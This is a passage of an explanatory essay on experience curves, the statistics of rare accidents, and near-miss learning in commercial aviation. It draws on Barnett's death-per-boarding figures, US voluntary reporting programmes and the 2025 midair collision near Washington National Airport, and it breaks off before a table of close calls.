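# Experience curves and near-miss learning in aviation, nuclear power, mining and frontier AI

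## Accident rates, experience curves and near misses

An accident rate is the number of accidents or deaths in an activity divided by the amount of that activity. Accident rates in several dangerous industries, including airline flying and coal mining, fell steeply over the twentieth century, and people usually explain the fall in one of two ways. One explanation credits accumulated experience. As an industry flies more flights or digs more coal, its people learn, and each new flight or shift carries a little less risk. The other credits near misses, because people who study an accident that almost happened can correct its cause before anyone dies. Engineers express the first explanation as an experience curve, a formula first used to describe the cost of building aircraft. The curve fits many accident records well. It is harder to determine whether a good fit is evidence about the cause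 of the fall, mostly for reasons that a few lines of algebra and some simple statistics can explain.

### Four terms

Exposure is the amount of activity that took place, measured in units such as flights, passenger boardings, hours worked or reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year). The accident rate is the number of accidents or deaths divided by exposure, so a driver who dents her car three times in 60,000 kilometres has a rate of one dent per 20,000 kilometres. The choice of unit can be misleading. Much of the risk of a flight lies in take-off and landing, so a rate per kilometre makes an airline with long routes look safer than it is.

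A near miss is an event that could have become an accident but did not, such as a driver glancing at her phone and drifting over the centre line when the oncoming lane is empty. A precursor is a near miss or an equipment fault that forms part of a known path to a disaster. For example, a dead smoke alarm battery is part of a path to deaths in a house fire, along with a fire starting and everyone being asleep. Because analysts know the path, they can assess how much of it remained. US nuclear regulators do this by scoring precursors on the conditional probability of disaster, which is the chance that the event would have ended in disaster, given what had already failed.

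### The experience curve

Write N for cumulative exposure, the total since the activity began. The experience curve is

rate(N) = a·N^(−b)

where a is the accident rate at the first unit of exposure and b sets how fast the rate falls. Doubling N multiplies the rate by 2^(−b), wherever on the curve the doubling starts. The rate therefore drops by the same share each time, and that share is the learning rate:

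learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

With b = 0.32, 2^(−0.32) is about 0.80 and the learning rate is about 20%. If an airline industry has ten accidents per million flights when its cumulative total reaches 100 million flights, the curve gives 8.0 per million at 200 million flights, 6.4 at 400 million and 5.1 at 800 million. Each halving of the rate takes nearly nine times the cumulative exposure. Plotted with logarithmic scales on both axes, the curve is a straight line of slope −b, which is how people usually recognize one. Some writers include the minus sign in b. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), for instance, defines the learning rate as 1 − 2^b with b negative, which is equivalent.

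The experience curve originated in aircraft manufacturing. According to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, T. P. Wright proposed in "Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes" (1936) that the average labour cost of an aircraft falls each time the number built doubles. In the modern version of the rule, unit cost falls by a constant factor with each doubling. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) tested forecasts from this rule on 51 products and technologies and found that the errors were about as large as its statistical model predicted.

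The step from costs to failures came in 1962, when J. T. Duane of General Electric noticed that the failure rate of equipment under test was related to accumulated testing time. According to *Reliability Growth Models*, a handbook chapter from Britain's Safety and Reliability Society, he had data on five kinds of system, including aircraft generators and a jet engine, and the relation applied to programmes in which engineers promptly modified the design after a failure. That condition is easy to overlook when people apply the curve in other fields, but testing doesn't make a generator more reliable unless someone redesigns the part that broke.

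At RAND, a research corporation that worked for the US Air Force, Mooz (1966), in *Relationships for Estimating Peacetime Aircraft Attrition*, fitted a formula to the loss history of each type of military aircraft and used it to estimate how many the services would have lost after any given number of flying hours. The formula is L = A·x^B, where L is total losses and x is cumulative flying hours. The accident rate at any moment is the slope of this curve, A·B·x^(B−1), so the formula is an experience curve with b = 1 − B. The average rate to date, L/x, is higher than the current rate by a factor of 1/B. With b = 0.32 the average is almost 50% higher, so comparing one paper's average rate with another's current rate will mislead. Mooz (1976), in *A Second Look at Relationships for Estimating Peacetime Aircraft Attrition*, used twelve more years of data and found that loss rates kept falling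 over the flying life of an aircraft type. By then the Air Force had adopted the method in its official publications.

His colleague Kamins (1968), in *Jet Fighter Accident/Attrition Rates in Peacetime*, compared the learning curve with a hyperbola and preferred the hyperbola, partly because it could follow the trends more accurately. As Trobaugh (1969) describes it in *The Pure Birth Process Applied to Navy Aircraft Accidents*, the hyperbola has the form F + c/k, where k is the number of years the aircraft has been in service and F is a rate it approaches but never goes below. Trobaugh, a trainee engineer at the US Navy's air systems command, instead made the accident rate depend on the number of accidents the aircraft type had already suffered. By 1969, then, analysts of military flying could measure experience by hours flown, years in service or past accidents. Any of these could serve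 because all three rise together as an aircraft type ages.

The plainest rival drops experience altogether and lets the rate fall by a fixed share each year:

rate(t) = r·e^(−ct)

where t is time in years and r the rate at the start. Here it makes no difference how much anyone flies.

### The Duffey and Saull curve

The most ambitious claim for experience comes from R. B. Duffey of Atomic Energy of Canada Limited and J. W. Saull of the International Federation of Airworthiness. Duffey and Saull (2003), in *Errors in technological systems*, gathered records of shipping losses, industrial injuries, car deaths, air crashes, chemical accidents, derailments, medical errors, nuclear events and mining accidents, some of them spanning about 200 years. They concluded that all the data follow universal learning curves and that error rates have a minimum above zero. Their curve is

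rate(N) = m + (r₀ − m)·e^(−N/k)

where r₀ is the starting rate, m the minimum and k a constant in units of experience. The assumption behind it is that each further unit of experience removes the same fraction of the errors that people can still remove. This differs from the experience curve in two respects. Equal additions of exposure bring equal proportional gains, where the experience curve needs a doubling each time, and the fall stops at m, while a·N^(−b) creeps towards zero for ever.

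Duffey and Saull (2009), in *Managing and Predicting Maritime and Offshore Risk*, found a minimum rate of about 0.05 accidents per vessel per year for British merchant and fishing vessels between 1994 and 2004. That is one accident in 175,000 hours if a vessel is afloat all the time. They note that aircraft, nuclear plants and chemical plants also do no better than one in 100,000 to 200,000 hours.

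To put different industries on one graph, they rescale both axes. The vertical axis is the share of removable errors that remain, (rate − m)/(r₀ − m). The horizontal axis, N, is experience as a fraction of either the amount at which the industry reached its minimum rate or the most it has accumulated so far. They report that one curve, e^(−3N), fits records of American boating deaths, car crashes, railway accidents, coal mining, oil spills and aircraft near misses, South African mining injuries, British heart surgery, latent errors in French data, and world deaths from lung disease between 1840 and 1970.

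Rescaling produces much of the apparent agreement between the records, since any record that went from high to low will start in the top left corner of such a graph and finish near the bottom right. The records also measure experience in different units, such as ship-years and tonnes of oil, and count different outcomes, from spills to deaths. The shared minimum in accidents per hour therefore depends on what each industry chose to call an accident. In the case of lung disease, it is also hard to identify the operator who is learning.

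The American shipwreck record, which runs from 1800 to 1971, has a worse problem. Duffey and Saull used 510 losses of ships over 500 tons, but they did not know how many ships were afloat. In the sample they print for the 1850s, which is sorted from the youngest ship at sinking to the oldest, each lost ship contributes one ship-year for every year of its age when it sank. Two ships that sank at age two therefore count as two losses in four ship-years, a rate of 0.5, and one that sank at age ten gives a rate of 0.1. The rate is always one over the age at sinking, so it has to fall from the top of the table to the bottom, whether or not any sailor learned anything. Duffey and Saull seem to have plotted this quantity, because their fitted curve starts at about 0.9 losses per ship-year and levels off at 0.08, which they read as ships lasting about one year at first and about 13 later.

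They multiplied this curve's experience constant by 30 to match it to a curve for the world fleet since the early 1970s, and checked that factor partly against the share of wrecks off American coasts in an atlas of shipwrecks and treasure. They extrapolate a minimum of 0.95 losses per 1,000 ship-years for the world fleet, and put the rate at the time of writing at nearly 2. They also report that the most probable loss rate had not changed in over 200 years, despite the moves from sail to steam and from wood to steel. They take this as a sign that crews dominate the risk, but it could equally mean that crews did not learn very much.

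This doesn't rule out a minimum rate, but it makes the graph of universal curves weak evidence for one, or for experience as the cause of the falls in accident rates. Arguments from the shape of a curve are also suspect in general, because several different processes can produce the same shape. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) derives exponential, logistic and power-law learning curves from a single model by varying the assumptions about the learner and the environment. Some of its curves level off short of perfection because the learner forgets as well as masters.

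### Experience or the calendar

Suppose that exposure grows exponentially, as it roughly does in an expanding industry, so that cumulative exposure is N(t) = N₀·e^(gt), with g the growth rate. Put this into the experience curve:

rate = a·(N₀·e^(gt))^(−b) = (a·N₀^(−b))·e^(−bgt)

The part in the first brackets is constant, and the rest falls by a fixed share each year. This is the calendar formula with c = bg.

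An accident rate can follow an experience curve even if nobody in the industry learns anything from operating. The rate might fall by 2.24% a year for reasons unrelated to the industry's own operations, such as better radar, stricter laws or stronger alloys. If cumulative exposure grows by 7% a year over the same period, a plot of the rate against cumulative exposure will fit an experience curve perfectly, with b = 2.24/7 = 0.32 and an apparent learning rate of 20%. A good fit therefore cannot prove that experience caused the fall, and more data with the same steady trends would not help.

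Lafond and colleagues credit Sahal with first pointing this out in 1979. They extend it to noisy data, showing that when experience grows at a constant rate, forecasts based on experience and forecasts based on calendar time have the same expected errors. Cumulative production in their data mostly follows a fairly smooth exponential, so the two methods perform about equally well in practice. Their formula for forecast error also shows that the effect of experience can be estimated more precisely when its growth varies more. If the industry in the example stopped flying for ten years, the experience curve would predict an unchanged accident rate, while the calendar formula would predict one 20% lower.

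Real industries rarely have an interruption like that, but wars come close. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) summarises work on military production in the Second World War that attributes the fall in costs about equally to accumulated experience and a separate time trend. This counts against giving either factor all the credit, though the evidence covers only costs in one unusual period, and accident rates may behave differently.

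The Duffey and Saull curve has a similar problem because exposure was steady. The world fleet in their data had about 30,000 ships afloat in any year, so cumulative experience grew by about 30,000 ship-years annually. Their experience constant of 600,000 ship-years is therefore equivalent to about 20 years, and plotting the curve against time instead of experience would not change its shape.

Causation may also run the other way, with falling accident rates causing part of the growth in exposure. Lafond and colleagues note that a fall in price can raise production. Better safety can similarly raise ticket sales as people come to trust aircraft. The curves cannot show what lowered the rates in each industry, and that explanation has to come from the industry's own history.

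### What a clean record is worth

Accidents in the safest industries are so rare that the rate itself is uncertain. Suppose that an accident has probability p on each trial and that n trials pass without one. If the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of it solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If n independent trials produce no accidents, the 95% upper confidence bound on the accident rate per trial, p, is about 3/n. This follows from setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives np ≈ −ln(0.05) ≈ 3 when p is small.

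A hundred flights without an accident are consistent, at 95% confidence, with an accident rate as high as 3%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes three million flights without an accident. A single accident in n flights raises the upper limit on the rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n. An operator whose true rate is one per million has a 37% chance of completing its next million flights without an accident, so its managers learn very little from one accident-free year. The flights also have to be alike. If engineers change the design halfway, flights on the old version are at best weak evidence about the new one.

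An apparent experience curve can also arise by chance when failures are few. *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, a NASA paper, explains that the cumulative failure rate (failures so far divided by time so far) can fall as fast as 1/t if one early failure is followed by a long period without any. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with b = 1, a learning rate of 50%, but it may reflect only bad luck at the start. The paper's own model has a brief group of early failures followed by a constant failure rate, so there is no further improvement to extrapolate after the first fixes.

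Accidents are rare, which is one practical reason to count near misses. If two accidents occur in a year, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run average runs from about 0.2 to 7 a year. A count of 400 near misses gives the near-miss rate to within about 10%. But the near-miss rate is a guide to the accident rate only while the same share of near misses turn into accidents and people report a steady share of them. A jump in reports may mean that the work has become more dangerous or that people have become more willing to report.

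### Falling rates and rising totals

The number of accidents in a year is the accident rate multiplied by that year's exposure, so the total can rise while the rate falls. Trobaugh's first sample case illustrates this with invented figures, because the Navy kept its real accident data secret. The rate falls from 23.6 to 3.9 accidents per 10,000 flying hours between the first and last reporting periods, but accidents per period rise from 4 to 14 because flying hours per period increase 21-fold.

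The imaginary airline industry with b = 0.32 does the same. Its cumulative exposure grows by 7% a year and so doubles about every ten years:

| Cumulative flights | Flights that year | Accidents per million flights | Accidents that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 7 million | 10.0 | 70 |
| 200 million | 14 million | 8.0 | 112 |
| 400 million | 28 million | 6.4 | 180 |
| 800 million | 56 million | 5.1 | 288 |

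Over thirty years the risk of each flight halves and the number of accidents a year quadruples. When cumulative exposure grows at a constant rate g, yearly exposure is g·N, and yearly accidents are

a·N^(−b) × g·N = a·g·N^(1−b)

While the industry keeps expanding at that pace, the yearly toll rises with N if b is below 1 (a learning rate below 50%), stays level if b equals 1, and falls if b is above 1. If yearly exposure stops growing, any positive b reduces the toll.

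## Airline flying: deaths per boarding since 1968

Arnold Barnett, a professor at the MIT Sloan School of Management, has calculated the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight for each period since 1968 by dividing passenger deaths by passenger boardings. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* gives his figures up to 2022. The last two columns below are calculated from those figures.

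| Period | Boardings per death | Improvement on previous period | Years to halve the risk at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 | | |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 | 2.1 times | 9.1 |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million | 1.7 times | 12.6 |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 2.1 times | 9.5 |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million | 2.9 times | 6.5 |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million | 1.7 times | 9.4 |

The risk fell by a factor of 39 over the 47.5 years between the midpoints of the first and last periods. That is 5.3 halvings, or one every nine years, and an average fall of 7.4% a year. The pace varied, but by 2022 the risk showed no sign of levelling off at the minimum that Duffey and Saull's curves predict.

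Barnett takes deaths mainly from the Flight Safety Foundation's accident database and boardings mainly from the World Bank. He includes deliberate attacks as well as accidents. He prefers to compare decades because one large crash can dominate a year's figure. Deaths rose from 12 in 2017 to 473 in 2018. He suggests that collision-avoidance systems, training and the work of regulators and investigators all contributed to the fall in deaths per boarding, but he doesn't claim to have explained it.

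The risk of death per boarding varies widely between countries. For 2008–17, MIT News' *Study: Commercial air travel is safer than ever* gives one death per 33.1 million boardings in the safest group, which included the United States, the European Union, China and Japan. The risk was one in 7.4 million in a middle group of fast-developing countries and one in 1.2 million elsewhere. By 2018–22, when the groups' membership was slightly different, the first two had both reached about one in 80 million. The third group's risk was 36.5 times as high, or about one in 2.2 million. These figures imply that the third group had roughly one in seven boardings and 85% of the deaths. The third group is improving about as quickly as the others, but Barnett says it could in theory improve faster because its airlines can copy what the safest countries have already worked out.

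Barnett and his co-author, Jan Reig Torra, left out of the series the deaths resulting from Covid-19 transmission on airliners, which they estimated at about 4,760 worldwide between March 2020 and December 2022. The published rates imply only about 1,000 deaths from accidents and attacks in 2018–22, so adding the pandemic deaths would put the risk at about one in 2.4 million boardings, close to its level in 1998–2007. It makes sense to keep them separate because deaths per boarding are meant to measure the risk to passengers. Most of the roughly 1,200 such deaths that they estimate for the United States before vaccines were widely available were of people who caught the virus from someone infected on a flight.

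### Fatal accidents through 2025

Barnett's published series ends in 2022, and deaths were high in 2025. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), attributes over 77% of that year's deaths on board to two crashes: Air India Flight 171 at Ahmedabad in June, and the collision of a PSA Airlines jet with an army helicopter near Washington in January. Counts for the year differ because each organization that publishes them has its own rules. The figures below come from IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026), the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, and Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026).

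| Organization | Flights covered | Fatal accidents in 2025 | Per million flights | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IATA | Passenger and cargo, jets and turboprops | 8 | 0.21 | 394 on board, 35 others |
| ICAO | Scheduled flights, larger aeroplanes | 4 | 0.11 | 387 |
| Boeing | Larger jets, except those built in China and the former Soviet Union | 3 | 0.09 | 67 on board, 16 others |

Boeing's total leaves out the deadliest crash of the year, Air India 171. Boeing excludes accidents whose cause an ICAO group still classes as undetermined, and this crash had that status when Boeing published its total.

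ICAO also reports deaths per passenger, which is the closest match to Barnett's measure. Its rate for 2025 was 78 deaths per billion passengers, or one per 12.8 million. If the risk had kept halving every nine years after 2018–22, it would have been one in 20 million by then, so the risk in 2025 was over 50% above the trend. But ICAO (2025) counted only 72 deaths in 2023. If flights that year carried as many people on average as in 2024, the combined rate for 2023–25 was one death per 18 million passengers, close to the trend value of one per 18.7 million for the middle of that period. The match is partly luck, since ICAO's coverage differs from Barnett's and its total includes people killed on the ground, but there is no sign of a break in the trend.

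IATA's figures are less encouraging. Its fatal accident rate improved from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–16 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–25, equivalent to halving about every 13 years. Its five-year average for accidents of all kinds, most of them non-fatal events such as tail strikes, fell from 1.97 per million flights in 2016 to 1.26 in 2021, and has stayed between 1.25 and 1.31 since. Inflation may explain part of the plateau, because IATA counts damage above $1 million as an accident and has not raised that threshold since 2005, so lighter damage now qualifies. Chance may explain part of the slower fall in fatal accidents. The 2021–25 rate is based on about 31 accidents, and its 95% interval runs from one per 3.9 million flights to one per 8.2 million. Halving every nine years would have produced one per 7 million, which is inside the interval, so the data are consistent with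 that trend but also with a slower one.

### Estimating a learning rate

Boeing's record suits an experience curve because it has both accidents and departures back to 1959. By the end of 2025 the world's jets had made 998 million departures and had 645 fatal accidents, 31 of them since the start of 2016. Using an earlier edition, the Flight Safety Foundation gives 686 million departures up to the end of 2014, with 25.6 million in that year alone, so the total at the end of 2015 was about 712 million. Mooz's formula for losses, L = A·x^B, passes through both points if

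B = ln(645/614) / ln(998/712) ≈ 0.15

Since b = 1 − B ≈ 0.85, the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−0.85), or about 45%.

The rest of Boeing's record doesn't fit b = 0.85. Between the midpoints of 2006–15 and 2016–25, cumulative departures rose from about 595 million to 855 million. At b = 0.85, the fatal accident rate should have fallen by 27%, but Boeing reports a fall of 60%. Matching that fall takes b = 2.5, a learning rate of over 80%. But b = 2.5 also implies about 90 fatal accidents per million departures when the fleet had made only 60 million departures, far above the rates in Boeing's data. As the Flight Safety Foundation reports them, those rates were just over 35 per million in 1959, when jets had hardly started flying, and below 5 by 1969.

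No single learning rate fits because growth in exposure slowed but the fall in risk did not. Cumulative jet departures grew very quickly at first, from a base near zero, but by only 3.4% a year between 2014 and 2025. With growth this slow, the experience curve and the calendar formula give different predictions, and the calendar formula does better. Barnett's figures up to 2007 alone imply that risk halves about every ten years, which predicts a fall of about 49% over the next decade. That is much closer to the observed 60% than the experience curve's 27% is. The comparison is rough, because Barnett measures deaths per boarding and Boeing measures fatal accidents per departure. The count of 31 accidents is also small, but even 44, the top of its 95% interval, would mean a fall of 43%.

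The 45% figure describes the last ten years of one count and is a poor basis for a forecast. The risk kept falling at a similar rate each year, even as each year's flights added a smaller share to the cumulative total.

Aircraft also changed over time. The Boeing 737 is a convenient example because several generations of it have flown. Accidents that killed someone and wrote off the aircraft occurred 0.87 times per million departures on the first models, the 737-100 and -200. The rate was 0.27 on the 737-300 to -500 and 0.08 on the 737-600 to -900. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* also attributes the improvement to the technology introduced with each generation. Both manufacturers have an interest in this explanation. The newer models also flew mostly in later years, with better warning systems and better training, so design can't account for the whole tenfold difference.

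### From a near miss to a fix

Other changes came from events in which something went wrong, many of which ended safely. In the United States, the people who can fix these problems learn of them through several channels, and each channel catches something the others miss.

The most formal way of learning from accidents is investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency that writes and enforces the rules. The separation matters because the FAA's own rules or air traffic controllers may have contributed to a crash. The NTSB covers accidents, which involve death, serious injury or substantial damage, and also serious incidents that could have affected safety. It can recommend changes but cannot order them. IATA found that states had completed only 63% of the accident reports due for 2019–23 in line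 with their treaty obligations. The share was 78% in North America and 19% in Africa, which also had the highest accident rate of any region in 2025. Poorer countries may have fewer completed reports and more accidents for the same reasons, but a missing report also prevents other airlines from learning what happened.

Investigators look only into events serious enough to attract their attention, so for smaller events the system depends on the people involved to report their own mistakes. The need for such reports became clear on 1 December 1974, when TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and flew into a ridge, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had come close to the same ridge in the same way. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

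The FAA responded with the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics report errors and hazards to NASA, which was a useful choice because it has no power to punish them. NASA staff remove names and identifying details before sharing a report, and they send out alerts about hazards that need correcting. In return, the FAA agrees not to use the reports as evidence against the people who sent them. It normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

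Once NASA has removed the names from a report, nobody can go back to the crew for more detail. The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) allows follow-up because employees report to their own airline. A committee with members from the airline, the FAA and usually the union then decides what to correct. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) describes a 2017 case in which an airline crew landed on a taxiway at an airport without a control tower and reported it through the programme. Speaking freely, they explained that the taxiway lights were the only ones they could see. A flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights, and other crews could easily have made the same mistake. The FAA reserves legal penalties for reckless conduct, flagrant violations and people who refuse to help correct a problem.

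Both kinds of report depend on somebody noticing that something went wrong. Under Flight Operations Quality Assurance (FOQA), an airline routinely copies the recorded data from ordinary flights and uses software to look for departures from set limits, such as an approach that was too fast or too steep. It can find these events even if the crew thought nothing of them or preferred not to mention them.

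However, a single airline may see an odd event only once and take it for bad luck. The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS), which began in about 2008, pools the reports and flight data. By 2018 its members included 46 airlines, and the operators supplying its data accounted for 99% of US commercial airline operations. Safety staff from airlines, unions, manufacturers and government also share information at InfoShare, a meeting held twice a year under rules that protect what they tell each other.

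The last step is to choose a fix, and the FAA and the industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) in 1997 to do so. CAST picks the hazards that matter most and agrees on measures against them, which it calls safety enhancements. Airlines adopt these voluntarily, but the FAA expects each airline to assess the risks that CAST identifies, and its inspectors may increase surveillance of an airline that has not done so. By 2018 members had adopted over 100 enhancements, and the latest 22 drew on ASIAS data. ASIAS then measures whether an enhancement had any effect.

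The TWA crash was a controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground without realising the danger. This type of accident went through all of these stages. In the 1970s the FAA required airliners to carry a device that measured the height above the ground and warned the crew if it was shrinking too quickly. Because the device measured straight down, it could give very little warning of a steep mountainside ahead. Its successor, the Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS), compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain, so it can warn of a ridge before the aircraft is above it. The FAA adopted a rule requiring TAWS in 2000.

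Pilots then reported through the voluntary programmes that some TAWS alerts seemed wrong or overcautious, and some crews were starting to take the alerts less seriously. Analysts at ASIAS worked out which conditions set off an alert when the aircraft was in no danger. CAST used their findings to write two safety enhancements, and reports of nuisance alerts fell. There was little room for a fall in crashes, because the FAA says TAWS and other technologies had by then virtually eliminated controlled flight into terrain from US passenger flying. Such crashes still happen elsewhere. ICAO recorded one in 2025, which accounted for over 10% of the year's airline deaths.

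### The 83% claim

The FAA reports that the fatality risk of US commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. The agency attributes the fall partly to CAST, "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities", though aviation officials often mention the figure in connection with CAST.

The FAA also doesn't define the baseline in its account, though it has to be an average over earlier years or an estimate of underlying risk. No passenger died in an accident on a US airline's scheduled flights in 1998, so comparing that year alone with 2008 could not show a fall. The choice of baseline matters because the numbers are small. A drop from six fatal accidents to one is also 83%, and a fall at least that large would happen by chance about one time in 16 even if the risk had not changed.

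If the FAA's figure is right, the US risk fell by 83% in ten years, halving about every four years. Barnett's worldwide trend would have cut it by 54%, leaving 46% of the original risk instead of 17%, or about 2.7 times as much. CAST explains at most this difference, unless it also contributed to the worldwide trend. Other measures, including the terrain-warning rule, account for part of the difference.

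ASIAS began pooling near-miss data in about 2008, so that data cannot explain a fall in risk that was complete by then. The gains of 1998–2008 came largely from preventing accidents with causes that had killed people for decades, such as terrain, wind shear and missed checklist items, all of which accident investigators had already described. CAST later set a target of cutting the risk by another 50% between 2010 and 2025, which is less than the 69% cut that the worldwide trend would have produced over fifteen years.

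### Which airlines learned, and from what

The national figures can't separate learning from other improvements made at the same time. Comparisons between airlines can do a little better, because all US airlines faced similar rules but had different accidents. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) gives accident rates for eleven large airlines in 1957–60 and 1981–86. The rate fell at all eleven, from 95.5 to 3.3 accidents per million departures at Alaska Airlines, for example, and from 13.2 to 7.8 at Continental.

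They wanted to know whether an airline learns more from accidents with many different causes or from repeats of the same one. Their data were the 1,346 accidents and incidents that the NTSB recorded for 310 US airlines between 1983 and 1997. Two coders sorted the causes of each event into 23 categories. The researchers then measured variety with an index that statisticians use for diversity:

H = −Σ pᵢ·ln(pᵢ)

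where pᵢ is the share of causes that fall in category i. An accident with two mechanical faults and one pilot error scores 0.64. One with a mechanical fault, a pilot error and a maintenance error scores 1.10. They then tested whether the variety of an airline's events over the previous three years, with recent years weighted more heavily, predicted its events per 100,000 departures. Their model also took account of the airline's size, age and profits, the severity and number of its past events, and the miles flown by the whole industry.

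The average rate was 4.07 events per 100,000 departures. When the causes across an airline's past events were one standard deviation more varied, its later rate was about 1.66 lower. Having one standard deviation more past events went with a rate only about 0.2 lower. Repeated errors of one kind did not reduce later errors of that kind, except in accidents with a single cause.

An executive the researchers interviewed explained how his airline had learned from two different accidents within a year. In one, a pilot took off without de-icing the aircraft, and in the other, mechanics forgot to replace the engine covers. After either one alone, the airline might have blamed an individual. Because the accidents were so different, managers looked for a common factor and found the company's pressure for on-time departures. Consistent with his account, airlines with more varied events later had fewer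 pilot errors, though this may be because the pilots themselves learned more.

The effect held for specialists, which fly only one or a few types of aircraft, but not for large carriers with mixed fleets. Events at the large carriers declined as the whole industry's cumulative miles rose, regardless of how varied their own accidents were. Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that these carriers have staff to study other airlines' accidents and face more pressure from regulators. A common problem with using miles to measure industry experience is that they accumulate while technology improves and rules get stricter, which makes the effects hard to separate.

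The variety result should also be treated with caution because the index depends on the causes that investigators wrote down. A thorough investigation finds more causes than a hasty one and may lead to better fixes, so some of the benefit may come from the quality of the investigation. This may not matter much in practice, since both explanations favour looking beyond the first person to blame.

Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, studied near misses as well as accidents, using US airline data from 1990 to 2007. Their statistical model for counts of rare events compared each airline with itself over time. Airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses without clear signs of serious danger.

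Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* gives two conditions for this learning. The near miss must fall into a recognized category, and people must know that the category has caused accidents before. Fire on board and ice on the wings qualify, according to Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren’t Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016), but an aircraft that rolls on the runway when it should have stopped does not. The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline 'near misses' could improve safety* adds faulty cockpit displays, congested taxiways and nuisance warnings, apparently as further examples of near misses that airlines overlooked. ASIAS and CAST later dealt with nuisance warnings from TAWS, so pooled data can capture at least some of the events that single airlines ignore.

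In March 2000, Southwest Airlines Flight 1455 made a steep, fast approach to a short runway at Burbank, California, went through a metal blast fence at the end and stopped near a petrol station. Such approaches had ended safely before, and each one made the next seem normal. An airline that monitored its flight recorders could have counted them, but someone would still have had to treat a safe landing as a warning. Experiments by Dillon and Tinsley suggest that people tend not to do this.

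The number of errors makes it harder to learn from near misses. Madsen cites studies in which crews made at least one potentially hazardous error on 68% of airline flights, and very few of those errors led to an accident. An airline can't investigate two-thirds of its flights, so it has to choose, and past accidents are the obvious guide. As a result, a new kind of danger gets little attention until it causes a fatal accident.

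Even a precise count of close calls can be hard to interpret. Madsen and colleagues describe a month of surveillance data from four US airports in which no two aircraft collided on a taxiway, but aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision 40 times. Atlanta had 21 of these cases and Memphis had 5, but Atlanta was much busier. Per 100,000 encounters between aircraft, Atlanta had 8 cases and Memphis had 30. Madsen and colleagues ask whether an airport with more close calls is more dangerous, or whether its controllers and pilots are better at handling aircraft close together. To answer this, someone would have to go through the cases and find out whether a pilot braked in time or the two aircraft happened to miss each other.

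## The 2025 midair collision near Washington: near misses recorded but not acted on

At 8:48 p.m. on 29 January 2025, American Airlines Flight 5342, a PSA Airlines regional jet, collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport (DCA). All 64 people on the jet and the helicopter's three crew members died. It was the deadliest air accident in the United States since 2001. Pilots, controllers and automatic systems had been recording close calls between airliners and helicopters at the airport for years.

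### The collision and its causes

The jet was coming in from the south when the controller asked its crew to switch to runway 33, a shorter runway whose approach crosses the river. The helicopter was flying south along the river on Route 4, an FAA helicopter route with a maximum altitude of 200 feet. One controller was handling both aeroplanes and helicopters, although the tower had enough staff to split the work.

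In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy described the last two minutes to Congress. The controller pointed out the jet to the helicopter crew twice. Both times a helicopter pilot replied that they could see it and asked for visual separation, which makes the crew responsible for avoiding the other aircraft by eye. But five aeroplanes were approaching from the south in the dark, and radio trouble cut out the word "circling", which would have warned the crew that the jet was going to turn across their path. Someone on the helicopter then pressed a microphone button while the controller was telling the crew to pass behind the jet, blocking the instruction.

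The jet's collision-avoidance system, TCAS, gives a spoken traffic warning and then, if the danger grows, an order to climb or descend. The warning came about 20 seconds before the collision. No order followed because TCAS suppresses these orders below 900 feet to limit false alarms, and the aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists several probable causes, starting with the FAA. The agency had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach, had not regularly reviewed its routes or the available data, and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision. The other causes include heavy reliance on pilots' eyesight to keep traffic moving, the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the airplane, the tower team's workload, and the Army's failure to ensure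 pilots knew how far off their altimeters could be.

According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a helicopter flying Route 4 at the 200-foot limit over the east bank would pass about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal approach to runway 33, and closer if it drifted over the water. Army standards allowed pilots to stray 100 feet from their intended altitude. In the 13 months to the end of January 2025, 260 of the 523 helicopter flights along that part of the route went above the limit at least once.

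Many Army pilots nevertheless believed that the limit kept them clear of landing aircraft. One had flown Route 4 about 200 times. On fewer than ten of those flights he had met traffic for runway 33, and each time the tower had told him to wait. This experience misled him, because his safety had depended on controllers' habit of holding helicopters, which no written procedure required.

### How often aircraft came close

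After the accident, analysts at ASIAS, the FAA's programme for pooling safety data, reviewed 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings at DCA between October 2021 and December 2024. They counted how often an airliner and a helicopter came within set distances of each other. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

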